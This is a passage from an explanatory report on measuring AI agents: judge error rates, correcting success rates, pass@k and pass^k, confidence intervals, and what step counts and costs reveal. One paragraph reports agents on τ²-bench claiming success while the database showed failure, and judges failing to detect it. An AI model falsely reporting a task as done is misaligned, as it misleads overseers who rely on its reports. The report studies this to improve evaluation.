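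The success rates differ little even though the judge gets many individual runs wrong, because false passes and false fails partly cancel. For Operator, people accepted 61.3% of runs and WebJudge accepted 58.3%, but the two disagreed on 16.3% of runs. These percentages imply about 29 false fails and 20 false passes. People counted 116 failures, so WebJudge accepted about one failed run in six. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which people and a language-model judge each accepted 29 of 245 runs, but only 22 runs were accepted by both.

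False passes seem to be the larger weakness of judges that rely on screenshots. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that the WebVoyager judge accepted at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, accepted between 1% and 8%. It writes its criteria before it sees the run, so it cannot adapt them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and scores the run with and without the screenshots to expose claims that they do not support. However, the comparison favors the new judge because it used GPT-5.2, while the other two used much older models.

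*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a checker that inspects the application before it writes its checks. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of failed runs as successful, compared with 27.9% for a judge that used only images. It recognized 71.3% of successful runs, compared with 75.0% for the judge, and it reached a definite verdict on only 78% of runs.

A judge that cannot see the records has little evidence for checking an agent's claim that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judges could detect τ²-bench runs in which the agent claimed success but the database showed failure. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification.

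### Asking people to judge

All of these error rates are measured against human verdicts, but people disagree too. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Two annotators who each independently misjudged about 6% of runs would agree about that often. Mistakes that both make, such as overlooking the same small detail in a screenshot, count as agreement, so the figure does not reveal them.

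How often human reviewers agree depends a great deal on the question they are asked. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers administrative work in healthcare, reviewers judged narrow subtasks against written criteria. They agreed with each other 93.3% of the time and with a language-model judge equally often, though on a sample of only 60 subtasks. Im's annotators, who were asked the broader question of whether an agent was right to change the records, agreed on only 75% of runs. If a judge agreed with annotators more often than they agreed with each other, it would mostly mean that the judge had learned to copy particular annotators.

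Human reviewers and automated audits also find different problems. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers cited lenient tests more often than any other problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the automated pipeline put that share at only 4.1%. Lenient tests are hard to spot because they cause no visible failure.

### What checker errors do to a success rate

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of failed runs that the checker accepts, and $b$ the share of successful runs that it rejects. Out of all runs, a share $p(1-b)$ succeed and pass, and a share $(1-p)a$ fail and pass anyway. The observed success rate is the sum:

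$$\hat p = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of failures and rejects 5% of successes.

| True success rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 86.5% |

Checker errors inflate the scores of weak agents the most, because weak agents have more failures for the checker to accept by mistake. If a checker accepts 10% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, an agent that never succeeds still scores 10%. An agent with a true success rate of 10% scores 18.5%, and one with a true rate of 40% scores 44%, so the better agent appears only 2.4 times as good when it is really four times as good. The errors cancel when the true success rate is $p = a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the share of failures accepted and $b$ is the share of successes rejected. Here that rate is two thirds. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge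 Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, and so overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above.

This explains how WebArena's checks could be both too lenient and too strict. Xue and colleagues give human and automatic success rates for four agents on WebArena runs from AgentRewardBench, and they report that 79.0% of the runs that the automatic checks accepted were real successes. The percentages fit a total of 310 runs. Of 119 real successes, the checks accepted 64, so $b$ is about 46%. Of 191 failures, they accepted 17, so $a$ is about 9%. With these values, the errors cancel at a true rate of 16%. An agent that does nothing scores too high, as Zhu and colleagues found, and any reasonably good agent scores too low:

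| Agent | Success rate according to people | Rate predicted by the formula | Rate according to WebArena's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 33.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 27.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 23.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.9% | 18.4% |

Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can reverse the calculation:

$$p = \frac{\hat p - a}{1-a-b}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. To use it, evaluators have people label some of the runs and compare the labels with the checker's verdicts. Lee and colleagues calculate that for the judge in their example, with an observed rate of 30%, it would take about 200 labeled runs to narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points, even if the judge could score unlimited runs.

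The correction works badly for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable as $a+b$ approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored transaction agents in real use and caught only about 20% of the types of problem that occurred. If it also missed 80% of failed runs, $a$ would be 0.8, and a one-point error in the observed rate would become an error of at least five points in the corrected rate. A report of almost no failures from such a judge is therefore very weak evidence of how many occurred.

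Measuring $a$ and $b$ once and reusing them for every new agent assumes that the checker has the same error rates for all agents. If it does, and $a+b$ is less than 1, the observed success rates are closer together than the true rates but in the same order. On WebArena, shared values of $a$ and $b$ predict the rates of three of the four agents to within three points. But the checks scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while people scored it nine points below. With 78 runs per agent, this could be chance, or GPT-4o may have more often phrased correct answers in a way that the checks rejected. Evaluators would need more labeled runs from both agents to tell which.

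## What does a success rate say about the next run?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs on a benchmark and the checker makes no mistakes. The next run has a 75% chance of success if its task is drawn at random from the same pool. The chance may be different if the agent repeats one particular task, because it might always succeed on some tasks and often fail on others, rather than succeed three times in four on every task.

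Repeated runs of the same task can differ because a small difference early in a run can change what follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs in which the same model tried to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file, and eventually put the new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", looked through the whole directory, and solved the task. The researchers had turned off random word choice, but rounding and scheduling on the hardware can still change a model's output.

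### Occasional success and repeated success

Two measures describe how an agent does over several runs of the same task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If there are $M$ tasks and the agent succeeds on task $j$ with probability $p_j$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \big[1-(1-p_j)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_j^k.$$

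When $k=1$, both equal the ordinary success rate. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, but how fast depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks:

| | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 0.996 | 0.32 |
| Agent two always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the rest | 75% | 0.97 | 0.53 |

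For agent one, pass^4 is $0.75^4$, or 0.32. For agent two, it is 1 on half the tasks and $0.5^4$, or 0.06, on the others, for an average of 0.53. An agent that always solved the same three quarters of the tasks and never solved the rest would score 0.75 on both measures. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power $k$. By this measure, agent one is therefore the least dependable agent possible with a 75% success rate.

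pass@k answers whether an agent can ever do a task, and pass^k whether a user can rely on it to do the task every time. ICLR Blogposts recommend the first where retries are possible and the second for production systems. Retrying also requires some way to recognize a success, such as a test suite, and failures that do no lasting harm. A benchmark restores the database before each run, but a shop can't do that after an agent has refunded the wrong customer.

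pass^k describes repeats of one task, so it does not give the chance of serving several different customers correctly. If four customers each bring a task drawn at random from the pool, both agents have the same 32% chance of getting all four right.

### Estimating the two measures

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so evaluators run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c_j$. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k with the original shop benchmark, give these estimators:

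$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \frac{\binom{n-c_j}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \frac{\binom{c_j}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Each fraction is calculated over every possible set of $k$ runs from the $n$. For pass^k, it is the share of those sets that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.33. Raising 8/10 to the fourth power would give 0.41. Milletarì and Kundu explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) that this shortcut is too high on average, because a success count above the expected number raises the result by more than a count equally far below lowers it.

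The estimators are right on average, but they can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success probability is 80%, that chance is about 17%. With ten runs, the estimator gives 2.2% after eight successes, 20% after nine and 100% after ten, and averages 17% only over many repetitions. Even a perfect record leaves room for doubt, because an agent that fails one run in seven has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

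The formulas also require separate, complete runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows the error that results from counting unit tests as runs. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1, even though both passed 40% of their tests and each agent made only one attempt.

### What repeated runs have found

Yao and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o had a 61% success rate in the simulated shop, but its pass^8, the rate at which it succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25%. If the agent had had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some tasks quite dependably.

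More recent agents show the same pattern. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on ThinkingBox, Microsoft's benchmark of business tasks, with 20 runs of each of its 507 tasks. Three of the results were:

| Model | Success rate | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on success rate and by 30 points on pass^20. With 20 runs per task, pass^20 is the share of tasks that a model solved in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half the tasks in every run, so it succeeded in only about 36% of its runs on the others.

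*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. Qwen3.8-27B consistently solved about 11% of the ThinkingBox tasks, inconsistently solved 78% and never solved 11%. These shares depend on the number of runs. A task that an agent solves 95% of the time has an 86% chance of looking consistent over three runs, but only a 36% chance over 20. A pass^3 from one benchmark therefore can't be compared with a pass^20 from another. Likewise, a checker that wrongly rejected 5% of runs at random would give a perfect agent a pass^20 of 36%. Counting runs that broke a rule along the way as failures would lower pass^k further.

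*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3, which requires at least one success in three runs, to pass^3, which requires all three to succeed.

Comparing the measures can also show what kind of improvement an agent has made. Further training on ThinkingBox-style tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically clear change in pass@5 or pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Although the average rose, the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks and rose on 291. With 20 runs per task, some of these changes were probably due to chance.

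Agents fail some tasks no matter how often they try. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides analytical tasks into tiers labeled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached 0.111. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal, so it got each task right either in all three runs or in none.

An agent can therefore be consistent without being good. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success:

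$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (2\hat p_j - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the observed success rate on task $j$. A task adds 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if exactly half succeed. Using true probabilities, agent one scores 0.25 and agent two scores 0.5. An agent that always fails scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. All the models were only modestly consistent. The researchers' broader reliability score, which also covers rephrased requests, tool faults and the agent's confidence in its own work, improved much less than accuracy did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs vary more. Weaker models may also fail more consistently, which would raise their consistency scores. The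 customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out those with known errors.

### How precise is the percentage?

If an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, with one run each, the standard error of its success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 10 points, either way, so the agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks.

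Running the same tasks again helps only partly. With $n$ runs on each of $M$ tasks, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the success rate into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{w}{Mn},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success probabilities $p_j$ between tasks and $w$ is the average of $p_j(1-p_j)$, the variance between runs of one task. More runs shrink the second part but leave the first unchanged. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for the two agents with 75% success rates would be:

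| Runs per task | Agent one | Agent two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.5 points | ±8.5 points |
| 20 | ±1.9 points | ±5.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.9 points |

Agent one does equally well on every task, so any task is as informative as another. The benchmark might by chance contain too many of the tasks that agent two always solves, and repeating them can't reveal this. These intervals are for predicting success on other tasks of the same kind. If the only question is how well the agent does on these 100 tasks, the first part of the variance no longer applies, and enough runs can make the estimate as precise as needed.

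Treating every run as a new task makes a success rate look more precise than it is. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu got an interval of about ±5 points by treating the 400 runs as independent, when the correct interval was about ±14. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one.

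Bjarnason and colleagues measured the noise between runs by testing 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the median level of noise, detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A claimed 2-point gain based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

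Their calculation covers only the noise on those 500 tasks. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the formula above, a single run would predict the agent's success rate on similar tasks to within about 4 points, and unlimited runs would predict it to within about 3.

Comparing two agents task by task can reduce the uncertainty in their difference without more runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 66. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 6-point difference has a confidence interval of about ±13 points. If their results differ on only ten tasks, and the second agent solves eight of those, the paired interval is about ±6 points, because tasks that both agents solve or both fail no longer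 add noise to the comparison.

### How the mix of tasks moves the average

All these intervals assume that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of the work that matters. Designers usually choose tasks deliberately, and their choices can change a success rate more than chance does. If a share $w_g$ of the tasks belongs to group $g$, and the agent succeeds on that group at rate $p_g$, its overall rate is

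$$p = \sum_g w_g\,p_g.$$

In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimization problems, one agent averaged 39.6% on easy tasks, 28.5% on medium tasks and 13.7% on hard tasks. It would average 34% on a benchmark with 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard tasks, and 21% if the shares of easy and hard tasks were swapped. This difference comes from the mix of tasks, so more runs would not remove it.

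The mix can also decide which agent comes first, because agents find different tasks hard. On ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues report these success rates by type of business:

| Domain | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| Auto insurance | 65.8% | 62.7% |
| Hotel booking | 50.0% | 68.1% |
| Bank IT support | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 66.2% | 54.6% |
| All tasks | 66.5% | 65.4% |

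The overall scores are too close to show which model is better, but GPT-5.4 leads by 18 points on hotel bookings. If bookings made up half the tasks and the other four domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5.4 would lead by 66% to 60%. A hotel chain would do better to weight the domain scores by its own workload than to use the published average. That average can be far from the score in a single domain. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.1% overall, but 68.6% on retail tasks and 8.3% on auto insurance.

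## What counts as a step, and what does the number of steps measure?

Steps per task looks like a simpler measure than a success rate, because nobody has to judge the result. But someone has to decide what a step is, and benchmarks have decided differently. The agent that changed a delivery address in the first example took four steps because each tool call and each message counted as one. With other units, the same run has a different length:

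| What counts as one step | Steps in the address change |
|---|---|
| A tool call | 3 |
| A tool call or a message to the customer | 4 |
| A thought, an action or a result | 11 |

The last row assumes that the agent writes a line of reasoning before each tool call and before the message. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), a study of programming agents, uses that row's unit. Earlier researchers counted a thought, its action and its result together as one iteration, so the same log can have about three times as many steps in one study as in another.

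### Several actions in one step

Many agents now carry out several actions each time they call the model. *HealthAdminBench* counts each turn of the model as one step, and GPT-5.4 took fewer steps there because it often did several things per turn. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, reports steps and tool calls separately. It also tests the same model with and without permission to bundle its calls:

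| Agent | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Cost per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per step | 190.5 | 190.5 | $76 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, bundled calls | 103 | 481.8 | $72 | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, bundled calls | 95.2 | 149.8 | $26 | 13.0% |

Bundling cut Claude's steps by nearly half, but Claude made 2.5 times as many tool calls and the cost stayed about the same. Claude with bundling took 8% more steps than GPT-5.5 and made more than three times as many tool calls. A reader who saw only the step counts would think the two agents did similar amounts of work.

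The definition of a step also affects how many actions a step limit allows. *ComponentBench*, the test of agents on web interfaces, gives every agent 20 steps. An agent using the Browser-Use tool can take four actions per step, so it gets up to 80 actions, while agents using the other three interfaces get 20.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) provides a human solution to each of the 369 tasks in the original OSWorld and reports its length in two ways. The single-action count treats every action as a step. The grouped count combines all the actions a person can do correctly from one view of the screen into one step. Clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter are three steps in the single-action count but one in the grouped count, because the person doesn't need to look at the screen again in between.

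| Application | Single actions | Grouped actions |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The average spreadsheet task is more than twice as long as the average browser task when each action counts as a step, but the two are almost equal in length when each group of actions counts as one. A person can select a cell, enter a formula and fill a column on the same sheet, whereas a click in a browser often opens a new page that the person has to read before going on.

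The choice of count therefore affects how wasteful an agent appears. An agent that takes 13 steps on an average spreadsheet task has no excess steps by the single-action count and 8.5 excess steps by the grouped count. The grouped count sets a target for agents that can plan several actions from one screenshot. Planning this way is sometimes risky, as Abhyankar and colleagues note, because new content on the screen can make the rest of the plan wrong.

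### Where reference lengths come from

Evaluators need to know how many steps a task requires to judge whether 13 is many or few. In a simulated building, software can calculate the shortest route from the map. Nobody has a comparable map of everything a desktop computer can do, so researchers usually rely on people for the number of steps to compare against.

The instructions given to those people matter. Abhyankar and colleagues wanted the shortest solution that a typical user would see. Two graduate students took the steps from each task's original source, such as an online forum answer, or worked them out themselves. They checked each other's solutions, then carried them out in the test environment to confirm that they passed. Xue and colleagues used the number of steps a human annotator needed on each website. For *ComponentBench*, one person did every task twice, and the researchers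 kept the shorter attempt after merging consecutive keystrokes and removing accidental resets.

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of office software, instead used testers who had never seen the applications. They averaged 5.6 steps on simple tasks and 41.4 on complex ones, and got only 61.2% of the complex tasks right. Their step counts include the extra steps people take while learning new software. An agent that matched those counts would be about as direct as a beginner, while one that matched the OSWorld solutions would be close to the best a user could do by hand.

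Two more people recorded 278 of the tasks in *ComponentBench* to test how much the reference step count depends on the annotator. Pairs of annotators took exactly the same number of steps on 71% to 84% of these tasks, and each person took, on average, 1.05 times the median of the other two. Four models tested on the same tasks took 1.27 to 3.02 times the human median number of steps when they succeeded, so differences between annotators cannot explain the gap between models and people.

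The number of steps depends far more on the interface than on who is using it. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) cites data on people and agents working with a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud for blind and low-vision users. Agents took 3.0 times as many actions with the screen reader as without it, and people took 2.9 times as many. If evaluators compared an agent using a screen reader with a sighted person using a mouse, the agent would look about a third as efficient solely because of the interface.

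An agent can sometimes finish a task in fewer steps than even a careful human reference. To correct the same error in forty rows of a spreadsheet, for example, a person might need dozens of clicks, but an agent could write a short script and run it in one step. Abhyankar and colleagues mostly ruled out scripts outside the operating-system tasks because a typical user would not write one. *ComponentBench* warns that agents with access to a page's underlying structure may have shorter routes than any a person can see.

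In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and direct file operations, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that works this way can take fewer steps than the human reference and still waste half of them. A step count below the reference shows that the agent found a shorter route than the person did, but not how much shorter the route could have been.

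### Steps, time and money

Step counts are a common but poor proxy for how long the user waits and how much the run costs, because steps differ so much in duration and price.

Abhyankar and colleagues timed two leading open-source agents from 2025, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 spent 53% of its time planning and 34% reflecting on its actions. GTA1 spent 75% planning and 23% judging its own plans. Moving the mouse and typing took less than 2% of either agent's time.

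On one task, the agents had to create a remote-login account that could open only one folder. Agent S2 finished in 50 steps and took more than 40 minutes. GTA1 used only 8% more steps, 54, but took almost twice as long. At every step, it requested four candidate plans from a model, repeated any call that failed to produce a valid one, and then used a judge to choose among them.

Steps also get slower within a single run. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because these agents send the model the history of the run again each time, including earlier screenshots. If the fixed instructions contain $b$ tokens and each step adds $h$ tokens to the history, the model reads $b+(t-1)h$ tokens at step $t$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the total is

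$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[b+(t-1)h\big] = bT + h\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, a 50-step run uses about 1.3 million input tokens and a 100-step run about 5.2 million, nearly four times as many. Abhyankar and colleagues observed this quadratic growth in GTA1's costs.

Two agents with the same mean number of steps can therefore have different costs. If one agent takes 30 steps on every task, it reads 495,000 tokens per task under the same assumptions. If another takes 10 steps on half the tasks and 50 on the rest, it also averages 30 steps but reads 695,000 tokens per task, 40% more. Cost grows more slowly with the number of steps if the agent sends only its most recent steps or a compressed history, or if the model's provider reuses its earlier processing of the repeated text.

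A change that saves steps can also make each step slower. Adding a text description of every element on the screen cut Agent S2's run on one image-editing task from 49 steps to 17, but each description took 3 to 26 seconds to produce. On a document task, the same addition raised the count from 21 steps to 50, the limit. Each result comes from a single task, so they are weak evidence of the average effect.

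The prices of different models widen the gap between steps and cost. *OSWorld-Pro* gives these averages for models tested in 2026:

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Steps | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53.3 | 39,595 | $9.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 60.2 | 41,377 | $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76.0 | 23,493 | $3.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 108.7 | 40,805 | $2.47 |
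| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 42.2 | 125,871 | $5.51 |

Luna took 13% more steps than Sol but had almost the same success rate at about a nineteenth of the cost. Sonnet 5 took twice as many steps as Sol at about a quarter of the cost. Kimi K3 took the fewest steps of the five models but wrote by far the most text, possibly because it took more actions in each step. Choosing among these models by step count alone would lead to either the highest cost or the lowest success rate.

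Steps still have some advantages over seconds and dollars. Two runs of the same agents in *ComponentBench* differed by at most 0.40 in mean actions per solved task, while mean times shifted by up to 11 seconds. Step counts are also unaffected by price changes. And on a live interface, as *OSWorld 2.0* points out, the screen can change during each round of looking and acting, before the agent's next move. For counting these opportunities for change, the relevant unit is the round, however many actions it contains.

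### How agents compare with people

Adding a human step count to the success rate separates agents that solve a task directly from those that get there eventually. ComponentBench's 2,910 short tasks, such as setting a slider or filtering a table, gave these results in 2026 for Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the highest success rate:

| What the agent works with | Solved | Solved within the human step count | Solved within twice the human step count |
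|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 95.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% |
| Screenshot and text description of page elements | 89.6% | 74.7% | 82.5% |
| Screenshot with numbered elements | 87.1% | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Screenshot only | 85.4% | 65.0% | 77.8% |

The agent solved the most tasks with Browser-Use but matched the human step count least often, even though it could combine several actions into one step. The human reference for the median task is only two steps, so one extra look at the page puts the agent over. Most of the shortfall disappears when the threshold is raised to twice the human count. The step count doesn't distinguish a wasted step from a useful check.

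Agents compare worse with people on time than on steps. On the tasks they solved, the fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on a harder set of 912 tasks, solved 65.4% of them and 34.1% within the human step count. It averaged 67 seconds per solved task, compared with 7 for a person. These ratios may not hold for the stronger models released since.

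Cristescu and colleagues found a similar range in late 2025. They work for UiPath, an automation company, and tested its agent running on three models, alongside agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

The lower ratios on complex tasks don't show that agents are more efficient on them. The human testers were learning unfamiliar software, which lengthened the human reference. The agents also completed only 12% to 28% of the complex tasks at the screen resolution used for the comparison. If the ratios cover only completed tasks, they mostly reflect the easiest ones for the agents.

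Xue and colleagues divide the agent's steps on each solved task by the human reference length and average the results. If $t_i$ is the agent's step count on task $i$, $\ell_i$ is the reference length, and $s_i$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, the average is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i\,(t_i/\ell_i)}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

In a 2025 test on live websites, OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person and up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. The other agents took about as many steps as a person. Operator explored each site more widely, while the others tended to commit to one route and were more likely to get stuck. Operator may have needed more steps partly because it solved harder tasks, but Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved nearly as many tasks in about as many steps as a person.

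The formula gives every solved task equal weight. Two extra steps on a two-step task raise the average as much as twenty extra steps on a twenty-step task, although the latter is far worse for the user.

Abhyankar and colleagues report that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They calculated this range by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its Weighted Efficiency Score, which was 15.6% or 9.6% depending on the human reference used. Because that score also penalizes steps spent on failed runs, the result is not a simple ratio of agent steps to human steps.

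### What long runs contain

An unusually long run can consist largely of one repeated mistake. GTA1 uses one model to select each action and another to locate where on the screen to perform it. In one task, GTA1 had to open a folder in a code editor. The planning model correctly output an instruction to click the blue "Open" button, but the other model kept giving the wrong coordinates, and the agent repeated the step until it reached the 100-step limit. Abhyankar and colleagues found correct plans with misplaced clicks in 23% of GTA1's failures.

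Another task was to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The agent failed after 100 steps, 72 of which it spent in ten loops. In the longest loop, it kept clicking near the browser's tabs instead of in the settings panel. That loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47 before the planner abandoned that approach.

To measure how common this was, Abhyankar and colleagues compared each step with the next in GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps. They counted two steps as part of a loop if at least two of these four matched: the plan, the action, the click position and the screenshot. Loops made up 66% of the steps in these runs. The agent recovered from 54% of the loops, abandoned its approach in 37% and hit the step limit in 9%.

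Misplaced clicks are only one cause of repeated actions. In *ComponentBench*, 55.8% of failed runs ended in a repeated action, and loops were common in every category of failure. One agent had to drag a meter to 42% on a bar about 100 pixels wide. It found the right bar but never managed to set the value. Another agent misread the order of cards it was supposed to reproduce, concluded that the board was already correct, and used all 20 steps to report that. Both runs reached the same limit, so their step counts don't distinguish poor mouse control from misreading the page.

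Loops also occur in successful runs. In one run on *OSWorld-Pro*, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions irrelevant to the goal. A pass/fail score would not reveal this, though an unusually high step count might prompt someone to read the log.

### Are failed runs longer?

In the 2025 tests by Xue and colleagues, three agents (Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator) took nearly twice as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. *OSWorld-Pro* found a similar pattern in newer models within individual tasks. All 14 models averaged more steps per failed subgoal than per completed one. The averages were 8.2 versus 4.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.3 versus 21.2 for MiniMax M3.

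Failed runs can average more steps than successful ones even if the agent never gets stuck, because hard tasks take more steps and the agent fails them more often. Suppose an agent always takes 10 steps on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones, whether it succeeds or fails. It succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and the benchmark has equal numbers of each. Its successful runs then average 13.6 steps and its failed runs 27.8. A similar effect probably contributed to the web-agent result, since average success was 31.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person six to ten steps than on tasks that take up to five.

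Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, separated the two explanations as far as existing data allowed. They collected 9,374 runs by 19 programming agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful runs on other tasks. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

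The agents that succeeded more often tended to read more of the code before editing it and to test more thoroughly, both of which add steps. This extra work may not explain their success, because a stronger model may be both more thorough and more likely to succeed for other reasons. Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task would hold both the agent and the difficulty fixed.

Runs with similar step counts can also differ greatly in what the agent did and whether it succeeded. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that used the same software but different models to try to fix the same one-line bug in Django. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, tested it several times and succeeded. The agent using GPT-4 took 36 steps, introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

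## How can success and steps be combined into one score?

The two agents that tried to fix the Django bug took almost the same number of steps, so their outcomes were enough to compare them. Comparing agents is harder when one succeeds more often and the other takes fewer steps. Researchers have proposed several formulas that combine success and steps into one score, and which agent ranks higher can depend on the formula.

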